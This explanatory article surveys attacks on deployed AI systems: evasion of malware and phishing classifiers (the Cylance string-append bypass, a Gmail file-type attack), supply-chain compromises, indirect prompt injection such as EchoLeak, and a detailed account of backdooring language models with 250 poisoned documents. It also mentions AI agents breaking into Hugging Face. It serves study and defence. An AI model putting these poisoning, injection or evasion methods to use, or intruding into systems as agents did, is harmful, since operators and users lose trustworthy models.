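# Attacks on deployed AI systems: adversarial machine learning, generative-system attacks and supply-chain attacks

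## The three classes of attack and the parts of an AI system they target

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make the system produce wrong or forbidden output, to steal the model or its data, or to use the system to break into computers connected to it. Researchers have published such attacks for well over a decade. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reprints a famous example from 2013, in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph of a school bus by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. An image-recognition model that had labelled the original photograph correctly labelled the altered one an ostrich.

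Security writers often sort the attacks into three classes. Adversarial machine learning exploits the statistical, data-based nature of a learned model, as the school-bus experiment did; the term also names the study of such attacks. A generative-system attack makes a model that produces text or images violate its operator's restrictions or instructions. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component the victim trusts, such as a software library, a model file or a hosting platform. The scheme comes from the *2024 AI Threat Landscape Report* by HiddenLayer, an American company that sells security software for AI. Official bodies keep more detailed catalogues. One is the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, which uses "adversarial machine learning" for attacks on generative models as well.

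### The parts of a deployed system

Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories use "AI system" to mean software and hardware that include a model as one component. For example, an insurance company might build an assistant for its claims staff. Its engineers download a large language model (a model trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language) from a public repository, train it further on several thousand of the company's old letters, and install it on the company's own servers. The assistant can search internal documents, read incoming mail and look up customers in a database. A separate, much smaller model, a phishing filter, blocks suspicious mail before the assistant reads it.

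The company has the least control over the training data. Its engineers chose the old letters, but they have never seen most of the text that the original developer used. This is typical because, as Smith and Ingram point out, collecting and labelling data costs so much that most organizations rely on public or commercial datasets. Anyone who can alter those datasets can influence every model trained on them.

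Training turns the data into parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A large language model has billions of them. The insurance company receives them as a model artifact, a file that stores or accompanies a trained model. Someone who can edit that file can change the model's behaviour without training anything.

The engineers give the model a system prompt, which IBM's *Mapping attacks on generative AI to business impact* describes as the developer's initial instructions to the AI. The insurance company's prompt might tell the assistant to discuss only claims and never to reveal a customer's address. When an employee asks a question, the software joins the system prompt, the question and any documents it has retrieved into one text and passes it to the model. Filters may check both this text and the model's answer.

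When a language model is connected to tools and data, its answers can trigger actions. Smith and Ingram give the example of LangChain, a framework that links language models to outside data and software. One of its components, built to answer mathematical questions, passed text to a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. A suitably worded question could therefore run arbitrary code on the machine that hosted the assistant. The danger came from the permission to execute the answer, since a wrong sum shown on a screen would have done little harm.

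Supply-chain attacks target the libraries, files and servers that an AI system depends on. In late 2022, test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch project kept in its own index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package of the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Under the settings in use, the standard installer chose the PyPI copy, so developers got the malicious package instead of the real one. It collected usernames, network addresses and files from their home directories and sent them out. The attack did not depend on how a model learns or answers.

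Smith and Ingram also count the run-time environment and the hardware, which are easy to overlook, as parts of the system. The insurance company's servers may be too small for the model as downloaded, so the engineers compress it by quantization, which stores each parameter with less precision, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32. Researchers have shown that this rounding can trigger planted misbehaviour, so tests run before compression can miss misbehaviour that appears in the compressed model the company deploys.

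### Training and use

During training, a program gives the model examples, measures its error as a number called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. During use, called inference, the parameters normally stay fixed and the model computes an answer to each new input. An attacker who can reach the training data or the parameters can attempt poisoning, which means changing them so that the model misbehaves. An attacker who can only send inputs to the finished model can attempt evasion, which means changing an input so that the model gives a wrong answer.

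In practice the two stages often overlap. Many online services continually retrain their models on user input, as HiddenLayer observed in *The Tactics and Techniques of Adversarial ML*, and an attacker can sway a recommendation system by feeding it a lot of doctored content. The insurance company has the same problem if it retrains its phishing filter each month on recent mail, because anyone who emails the company then contributes to the training set. The UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* covers vulnerabilities in design, development, deployment and maintenance, so a model that was sound at release can still go wrong later.

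The phishing filter is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose that it looks at only three things: the number of links in a message (L), whether the sender is unknown (U, which is 1 or 0), and the number of urgent phrases (P). It computes

score = 1.5L + 2U + P − 5

and blocks the message if the score is above zero. A fraudulent message with two links, an unknown sender and one urgent phrase scores 3 + 2 + 1 − 5 = 1, and the filter blocks it. With one link removed the score falls to −0.5 and the message goes through, although the fraud is the same. The points where the score is exactly zero form the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs at which the classifier's answer changes. In this example it is a flat plane in three dimensions. The boundary of an image classifier is a complicated surface in a space with one dimension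 for every value in the image.

How an attacker finds a way across the boundary depends on access. With white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's internals, the attacker can read off the weights and see that dropping a link lowers the score by more than dropping an urgent phrase. A neural network has no such short list to read, but the attacker can compute its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value changes. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, one of the standard techniques that Smith and Ingram describe, then moves every input value a small step ε in the direction that increases the loss:

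x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Here x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. The change to each value is tiny, but the effects add up. If a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values and the weights average 0.05 in absolute value, changing each pixel value by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the score by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5.

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, so they have to send variants and work out from the answers where the boundary runs. Techniques such as the HopSkipJump attack do this by estimating the nearby boundary from few queries and refining the altered input step by step. Outsiders have at best black-box access to the insurance company's phishing filter, but anyone can download the language model behind its assistant and study the original parameters, though not the changes the company made in its own training.

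Smith and Ingram doubt that the gradient methods in academic papers are much of a guide to attacks in the field, where an attacker may be unable to compute a gradient. An intruder who already has access to the company's network can often reach the same goal more easily by tampering with the parameters, slowing the system down or flooding it with inputs that set off false alarms. Their argument assumes the attacker has that access, which someone who can only send the company email does not.

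Unlike the phishing filter, the assistant is a generative model. It produces new text piece by piece, and an answer has no single correct label. An attacker usually wants the assistant to break a rule, such as the one about customers' addresses, and can often try to make it do so using ordinary language.

### The classes as HiddenLayer defined them

Pearcy (2024) set out the three classes in *Understanding the Threat Landscape for AI-Based Systems*, HiddenLayer's short guide to its 2024 report. Adversarial machine learning attacks target the algorithms, "aiming to alter their behavior, evade detection, or steal the underlying technology". Pearcy included data poisoning, evasion and model theft in this class. In data poisoning, attackers modify entries in an existing dataset or add doctored data of their own. In evasion, they query a model repeatedly to learn its decision boundaries, and Pearcy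 reported such attacks on systems from spam filters to intrusion detectors.

Pearcy uses "model theft" to cover stealing the model itself, making a near-identical replica and reconstructing the training data. Attackers make replicas through model extraction, which recovers a model's parameters or a working copy of its behaviour from its answers to queries. Other attacks target the training data. In membership inference, as Smith and Ingram explain, the attacker submits a record and checks how confident the model is, since unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker works back from the model's outputs to the data, and researchers have reconstructed recognizable faces from facial recognition models this way. For an insurance company that trained a model on customers' letters, exposure of those letters could be worse than losing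 the model.

Pearcy defines attacks on generative AI as focusing on "bypassing filters and restrictions of AI systems to generate harmful or illegal content". Pearcy's class also includes prompt injection, which manipulates a chatbot into actions its operator did not intend, and code injection, which lets an attacker run arbitrary code, as the LangChain flaw did. A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to produce output that its restrictions forbid. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text comes from an outsider, who places instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The insurance company's assistant is open to this because it reads incoming mail.

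Supply-chain attacks occur when "a trusted third-party vendor is compromised" and its product with it. Pearcy named model repositories, outside contractors and machine learning tools as the weak points. Pearcy's definition does not mention malware and is wider than the common description of this class as conventional malware delivered through AI platforms, libraries and models, though that description fits much of what attackers do. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, concerns models that execute unauthorized code and arrive through compromised development tools, tampered libraries and pre-trained models. HiddenLayer's own researchers had demonstrated the principle by using a PyTorch model to release a sample of the Quantum ransomware, their chosen payload, on a Windows computer. They noted that most popular anti-malware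 products offered little or no scanning of such files.

HiddenLayer sells software that protects models from bypass and theft, so it has a commercial interest in making these attacks look dangerous. Its backers include the venture funds of Microsoft and IBM. The company traces its origin to 2019, when its founders worked at the antivirus maker Cylance. By its account, attackers learned to build files that could evade Cylance's detection model and infect every customer. Dark Reading, in *Startup Aims to Secure AI Machine Learning Development* (2022), attributed the bypass to researchers, which makes it less alarming.

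The company's survey figures need the same care. The BetaNews headline *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* (2024) came from HiddenLayer's survey of IT leaders. IBM, which also works in AI security, wrote that only a small number of real-world attacks on AI had become public. These claims are hard to reconcile unless many companies kept their incidents quiet or reported "breaches" that were not attacks on a model. Pearcy conceded that the scale of the problem was difficult to assess. The three definitions do not depend on the survey, however. HiddenLayer's later *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) instead lists five threat areas, with separate entries for poisoning, evasion and the manipulation of what an AI agent retrieves or stores in memory.

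Security engineers also describe attacks by what the victim loses. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can obtain information, so an attacker who extracts customers' letters from the assistant violates it. Integrity means that data and systems stay correct and free of unauthorized changes, so an attacker who poisons a phishing filter violates its integrity. Availability means that a system works when its users need it, and an attacker who floods the assistant until it stops answering makes it unavailable. IBM applies the same three terms to the platforms on which companies build and manage their models, where a single intruder may be able to compromise confidentiality, integrity and availability together.

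### Eight cases

Three of the cases concern adversarial machine learning. In the first, attackers evade malware and phishing detectors by altering a file or web page until the detector passes it. In the second, an experiment with 250 poisoned documents shows how little training data an attacker may need to control to plant a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In the third, outsiders copy models through their public interfaces, which shows how much they can recover from a model's answers alone.

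In the attacks on image generators, users get forbidden pictures past safety filters. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant much like the insurance company's. It allowed indirect prompt injection through hostile instructions hidden in an email.

The remaining cases are supply-chain attacks. Malicious model files on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, can run an attacker's code when users trust and load them. The code runs during deserialization, the rebuilding of objects in memory from a stored file. Users place the same trust in software libraries such as LiteLLM, which programs use to call language models and which was compromised in March 2026. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face itself, which illustrates the risks of an attack on the host.

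## Evading a classifier: malware and phishing detectors

Older antivirus programs recognised malware mainly by signatures, patterns copied from files that analysts had already examined. Cylance sold a product that relied on a neural network instead, to catch malware nobody had seen before. In July 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, showed that a simple evasion attack, adding harmless text to the end of a file, could get most malicious programs past it.

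### How the Cylance bypass worked

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Skylight Cyber's researchers started from the product's log, which scored every file from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). Their test file was Mimikatz, a hacking tool that extracts passwords from Windows, with a single byte changed. It scored −852, so the model had caught a variant of a known tool.

Cylance shipped the model to customers as part of the product, so the researchers had it on their own computer. They wrote a small program that called the product's scoring function, which let them score any file and watch the calculation run. The product measured thousands of properties of a file, such as its timestamp and number of sections, and converted them into 7,000 numbers, called features. Three matrix multiplications turned the features into 256 numbers, then another 256, and finally one score.

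Most of the features looked hard to change without breaking the program, but a large group depended on strings, the readable text inside the file. The product looked up each string in a table, and every match changed the values of some features. An attacker can add strings to almost any program without affecting how it works, because text appended after the end of the code never runs.

The researchers still had to find out which strings would help. They got a clue from a separate list of exceptions that Cylance used to override the model's output for a few dozen families of programs. One entry was a popular online game. They guessed that the game had once set off false alarms and that Cylance had then retrained the model to accept it, which could have left the model biased towards the game's text. They bought the game, extracted its strings and appended them to Mimikatz, which raised the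 score from −852 to 999. After they dropped the strings that the model did not use, about 60 KB of text was enough.

The method got all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 past the detector, and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. In the CERT Coordination Center's public notice of the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder gave the reported success rate as about 85% and added that Cylance's own tests had found 50%. Cylance also said, in a post quoted in TechBeacon's *When machine learning is hacked*, that the manipulation worked only "in limited circumstances". Even at 50%, an attacker could expect about half of their malware programs to get through without rewriting them.

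Cylance released a patch on July 21, three days after the publication. The patch made the file-reading software check for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company said the flaw was fully fixed. Skylight Cyber reported in September that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the enterprise edition. Spring and Householder expected the patch to stop the published strings but thought that attackers could "almost certainly" still evade the detector using the remaining features.

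### The arithmetic of a linear classifier

The reason lies partly in how classifiers add up evidence. The insurance company's phishing filter was a linear classifier with three features. With n features xᵢ and weights wᵢ, such a classifier computes

score(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where b is a constant. Suppose that it blocks a file when the score is above zero. An attacker changes each feature by some amount δᵢ, which may be no larger than ε in either direction. The constant cancels, and the score moves by

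w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Each term is at most ε|wᵢ| in size, so the sum is at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). The attacker reaches this limit by subtracting ε from every feature with a positive weight and adding ε to every feature with a negative weight.

With 1,000 features of weight 0.01 and ε = 0.1, each feature moves the score by 0.001, but together they move it by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. A file that scored 0.9 now scores −0.1 and passes. To get the same effect from one feature, the attacker would have to change it by 100. A small limit on every feature suits images, where a person might notice a larger change.

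The attacker's budget is different for malware. No person looks at the bytes, so the attacker doesn't need to keep the changes small, and the budget depends on which features the attacker can change at all. If S is the set of those features, wᵢ is the weight of each and rᵢ is how far each can move in the useful direction, the attacker can shift a linear score by the sum of |wᵢ|rᵢ over S. The file passes if that sum exceeds the score's distance from the threshold. Cylance's model was a neural network, so the formula only approximates it, but the same reasoning applies. The string features belonged to S and had a large combined weight. Cylance removed the most exposed ones, which made S smaller but still left features the attacker could change.

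### Gradients, queries and substitute models

For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is simply w, as Battista Biggio and colleagues note in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), the online version of work they first presented in 2013. An attacker who knows w knows the best direction at every point. In a neural network the gradient differs from one input to the next. Close to a given input x, though, the network behaves almost like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient at x:

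score(x + δ) ≈ score(x) + ∇score(x)·δ

The approximation gets worse as δ grows, so attackers take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new point and repeat. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, also checks the altered input after each step and, if it is further from the original than the attacker allows, moves it back to the nearest permitted point. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes only one step, which makes it faster but usually weaker.

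*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces evasion research back well before neural networks became common. Two groups showed in 2004 how to fool linear spam filters. The taxonomy also notes that methods that work on images often produce files or network traffic that could not exist. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a byte in a program has to be a whole number, and the wrong change stops the program from running. Someone attacking a malware detector can use the gradient to choose promising positions in a file, but then has to try actual byte values there and keep the file working.

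All of this requires the model's parameters. An attacker without them can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. If the detector returns a numerical score, the attacker can raise one feature slightly, lower it slightly and compare the two scores to estimate the slope for that feature. With 1,000 features, this takes 2,000 queries per step, and much of the research has aimed to reduce that number. If the detector returns only "blocked" or "allowed", the attacker can start from an input that passes and move it gradually towards the one they want, checking at each step that it still passes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) applies a query-based attack to phishing detectors by altering the HTML, the code that describes a web page.

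An attacker who cannot send many queries without attracting attention can train a substitute model for the same task, use its gradients to find an input it misclassifies, and send that input to the real target. Such attacks often transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries. Some attackers train the substitute on the target's outputs, so model extraction can be a step towards evasion. Researchers used this method to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

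### An attack on Gmail's file scanner

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tests these methods on Gmail. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission. Gmail can't practically run every malware scanner on every attachment, so it first looks for known signatures, then uses file-type detectors to decide which specialised scanner should examine the file. One of these detectors is Magika, a small neural network. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the file can go to a scanner that wasn't designed for PDFs, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

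Google had published Magika with its parameters, and Gmail used the same ones at the time, so outsiders had white-box access to part of a production security system. Magika reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. The researchers first altered files without checking whether they would still open, and changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time. They then tested seven common formats, changing only parts that can be altered without damaging the file, such as comments in a PDF or names inside a ZIP archive. Changing 13 bytes still worked in 90% of cases, and the attack always worked when there was no limit on the number of bytes.

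Getting malware through Gmail's full set of defences took more effort. Gmail blocks some file extensions outright, and it seemed to send any file named as a PDF to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified it, so the researchers removed the extension. To avoid being stopped by the signature check, they also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed. Gmail delivered the altered file to another of their accounts, and it opened normally on a Linux computer. The 90% success rate therefore applies only to Magika. The attack on the complete system was demonstrated once, under favourable conditions, and many recipients might hesitate to open an attachment with no extension.

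### What attackers in the field did

Criminals seem to use much less mathematics. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers use simple tactics and that companies have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its commercial phishing detector, which uses deep learning to analyse the appearance of web pages.

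The detector sends pages with uncertain scores to human analysts. Vassilev and colleagues report that the team identified 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 such samples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, presumably the logos and other pictures the detector uses to recognise an imitated brand. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues mention 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022 alone, and neither source explains the difference. Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data and had nothing to do with evasion.

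A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" and never reached the analysts, so 100 out of 4,600, about 2%, is not the rate at which attackers evade the detector. The pages in the sample had only partly succeeded, since a person still had to look at them. The case is good evidence that old tricks make a modern detector uncertain, and weaker evidence that nobody uses more advanced ones. Near the end of the slides, the speakers asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

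A 2021 contest suggests why attackers still use simple methods. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose internals they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied entirely on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winners submitted theirs last. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that human effort is a significant part of what an attack requires, and that researchers leave it out when they count only queries.

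Attacks on face recognition need even less equipment. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for American state agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes (synthetic images or video of a real person) to claim unemployment benefits. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licences verified in a fraud worth $2.5 million. ID.me could count only the attempts it noticed, so we don't know how many people got through unnoticed, but there is little doubt that evasion for money happens on a large scale.

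Sources disagree about whether the Cylance bypass was a research demonstration or a real attack. Vassilev and colleagues list it among demonstrations by researchers that "did not result in attacks in the wild". HiddenLayer says a real-world attack on the model led to the company's founding, and its founders recall in DEVOPSdigest's *HiddenLayer Emerges from Stealth* that they "led the relief effort". According to an account on the website of ReversingLabs, a software security firm, "threat actors" inferred the model's weights by interacting with the product and then published a universal bypass.

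These accounts very probably describe the same event. The year, the product and the publication of a "universal bypass" all match Skylight Cyber's work, as does Dark Reading's mention of researchers, and criminals with a working bypass would have had strong reason to keep it secret. The ReversingLabs account has one detail wrong. Skylight Cyber did not need to infer any weights, because the model was already on its computer. The "attack" was real in the sense that it worked on a product customers were using.

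It is less clear than NIST's wording suggests whether criminals later used the method. Skylight Cyber released its list of strings in September 2019, when by its own account the home edition was still vulnerable. If anyone used the list successfully, the product would not have flagged their file. But none of these accounts names a victim, so they are better evidence of a serious flaw than of a criminal campaign.

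### Defences and their costs

Many proposed defences have failed soon after publication. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and that another broke 13 defences by designing a separate attack for each. Testing a defence only against existing attacks gives little evidence of how it will fare against someone who knows how it works. Vassilev and colleagues consider three approaches to have held up reasonably well.

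Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. At each step the program alters the training examples so as to fool the current model, and then adjusts the parameters θ so that the model still gives the correct label y:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Training takes much more computation because the program has to run an attack at every step. The model also tends to lose accuracy on ordinary inputs.

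Nasr and colleagues measured that loss for Magika. Without adversarial training, it identified 99% of ordinary files correctly. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes reduced this to 97%, which raised the number of errors per million files from 10,000 to 30,000. Training against changes of up to 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. When the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for, nearly every attack succeeded. The team did not pursue the method further.

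Randomized smoothing works at the time of use. The system adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common answer. This comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ and that the classifier gives the same answer for a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no change to the input smaller than

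R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the combined answer. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. The method requires many runs per input instead of one, and some inputs get no useful guarantee. It also suits images much better than programs, since it covers small changes, not ones as large as 60 KB of appended text. The third approach, formal verification, uses logical methods to prove that no permitted change can alter the answer. It is exact, but it requires so much computation for large networks that its use remains limited.

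Google wanted a defence for Gmail that needed fewer resources. Because attackers could study the public version of Magika, Nasr and colleagues retrained the model from a new random starting point to make a private version. Attacks built on a single substitute model then succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, down from about 90%. But attackers can retrain models too, and when the researchers built files that fooled many substitutes at once, the success rate rose back towards its original level. They next had the private model read the file from secret positions, but an attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes still evaded this defence in more than 90% of cases.

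The defence that Google eventually installed scrambles each 16-byte block of a file before the model reads it, using a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled data. Attackers can still change any byte, but without the key they cannot work out how the change will alter the model's input. Even with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, the researchers needed to change 50 bytes to succeed in 20% of cases. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

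That is a large improvement over 13 bytes and 90%, but a narrower one than it looks. The 20% applies only to transfer attacks. Someone who obtained the key could attack the model directly, and someone who could send it many queries could also attack it directly, with more success than by transfer. A malware author could also change more than 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues say that they have not solved the problem of adversarial examples, and that they aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system. They are also unsure whether the trick would work on harder tasks, where scrambling might destroy the subtler patterns that a model needs.

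Most practical advice is therefore to avoid depending on one model. Spring and Householder recommended that companies scan downloads at the mail server or web proxy as well as on the computer, and that makers of security products keep their signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Facebook's spam system, another of the cases that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, has several layers. The first layers stop attacks that involve many attempts, and the system uses deep learning mainly on the few events that reach the last layer. It also delays its verdict, so spammers get little feedback to learn from.

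Several detectors can still miss the same file. CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* describes a public dataset for malware research that includes a separate set of 6,315 malicious files. When these files first appeared on VirusTotal, which checks uploads with many antivirus products, none of the products flagged them, and it took at least 30 days for enough products to flag them as malicious. Some malware writers may have been trying to fool a classifier and others may just have written something new, but the selection rule does not separate the two. The older version of the dataset had become too easy to be very useful for comparing detectors, as its first benchmark model scored 0.999 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

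## Poisoning training data: a backdoor from 250 documents

Poisoning training data changes the model itself, so the attacker can exploit the change for as long as the model stays in use. An attacker who evades a malware detector, by contrast, has to disguise every new file. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic (the American company that makes the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could put a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount of text.

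### Kinds of poisoning

Availability poisoning makes a model perform worse overall. In an early experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers padded spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail and added it to a spam filter's training data. The filter then blocked more legitimate mail.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's output only for a few inputs the attacker chooses. If an attacker can label some of the messages the insurance company uses to retrain its phishing filter, they could add several near-copies of one fraudulent email, all labelled harmless. The filter would probably learn to let that email through while classifying other mail as before.

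Backdoor poisoning trains a model to give a wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. In the 2017 BadNets experiment, researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabeled those pictures as a single category. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into that category. Another team used sunglasses and earrings as triggers in face recognition systems. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because testers don't know the trigger and the model behaves normally without it.

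In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. For example, a malware author can upload files to a threat-sharing service, but antivirus products label them. The attacker has to build files that mislead the model even when labeled correctly, which usually takes more files than if the attacker also controlled the labels. Clean-label attacks can also be targeted or plant a backdoor.

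Model poisoning alters a model's parameters directly rather than through its training data. It is a particular risk in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server merges their updates. One participant can send a malicious update, though most backdoors planted this way fade if the attacker stops taking part. An attacker can also publish a ready-made model that contains a backdoor, which is also a supply-chain attack. Such a model needs no malicious code, unlike the malicious model files found on Hugging Face. Researchers have shown that some of these backdoors persist after the victim trains the model further.

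### The experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, following a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The training sets therefore ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

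Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write nonsense whenever it met the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. Anthropic says nonsense was a practical choice because it can be measured during pretraining or as soon as it ends, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code shows up reliably only after further training. An attacker could also do some damage with nonsense by putting the trigger on a website to make models useless when they read it.

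To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to each token tᵢ based on the tokens before it. A model that splits its probability equally among 50 tokens at every step has a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

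With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model size by the end of training, while perplexity without the trigger stayed low. Anthropic's charts show a final increase of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. Dilution cannot explain why the smallest model had the weakest result, because it had the least clean text to dilute the poison. With 100 documents the attack failed in every size, and with 500 the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

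Bigger models were trained on more clean data, so comparing across sizes changes both model size and the amount of clean data. Bigger models also need fewer examples to learn, which might have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. The team therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. For the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the full training set held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The team ran each combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

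Another set of experiments, which needed less computation, tested a different behaviour. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples. In a further test, a backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so a buyer comparing scores would have had no reason to suspect it.

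### How the model learns the trigger

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that comes next in the training text. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely in similar contexts.

The model learns nothing unusual from the opening of a poisoned document. After the trigger, it gives high probability to tokens that would continue the sentence, but the next token is random. If the model gave that token a probability of one in a billion, the loss is 20.7. The training program raises the token's probability, then does the same for each of the hundreds of random tokens that follow. No token follows the trigger more often than any other, so the model lowers its loss by spreading its probability over the whole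 vocabulary rather than by memorising a particular word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an even spread gives each one a probability of 1 in 100,000 and cuts the loss to 11.5.

The poisoned documents begin with different texts, so only the trigger reliably predicts the nonsense that follows. Training on many of these documents adjusts the model's parameters to link the two. When a user's prompt later contains the trigger, the model spreads its probability over possible next words as it learned to in training, and produces nonsense.

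This also suggests why extra clean text did so little to weaken the attack. Ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. The attack also depends on how the poisoned examples are spread across batches, the groups of examples used for each update of the model's parameters. When the researchers put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the attack needed more of them to succeed. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

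### A shrinking share of the data

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. A model with N parameters trains on about 20N tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 20N = 21,000 / N

The share halves each time the model doubles in size. An attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to write more documents for a larger model. The last column below uses 0.1%, the share in an earlier poisoning experiment from 2024.

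| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If the pattern continued, 250 documents would be enough to poison even the largest commercial models. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion training tokens, so the poisoned documents would make up about one token in 26 million. Souly and colleagues tested no model near that size, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

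The figure of 250 is also specific to one training setup. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to switch languages, changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, changed the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The number needed still depended little on dataset size. At a fixed learning rate, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

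### Harmful behaviour and later training

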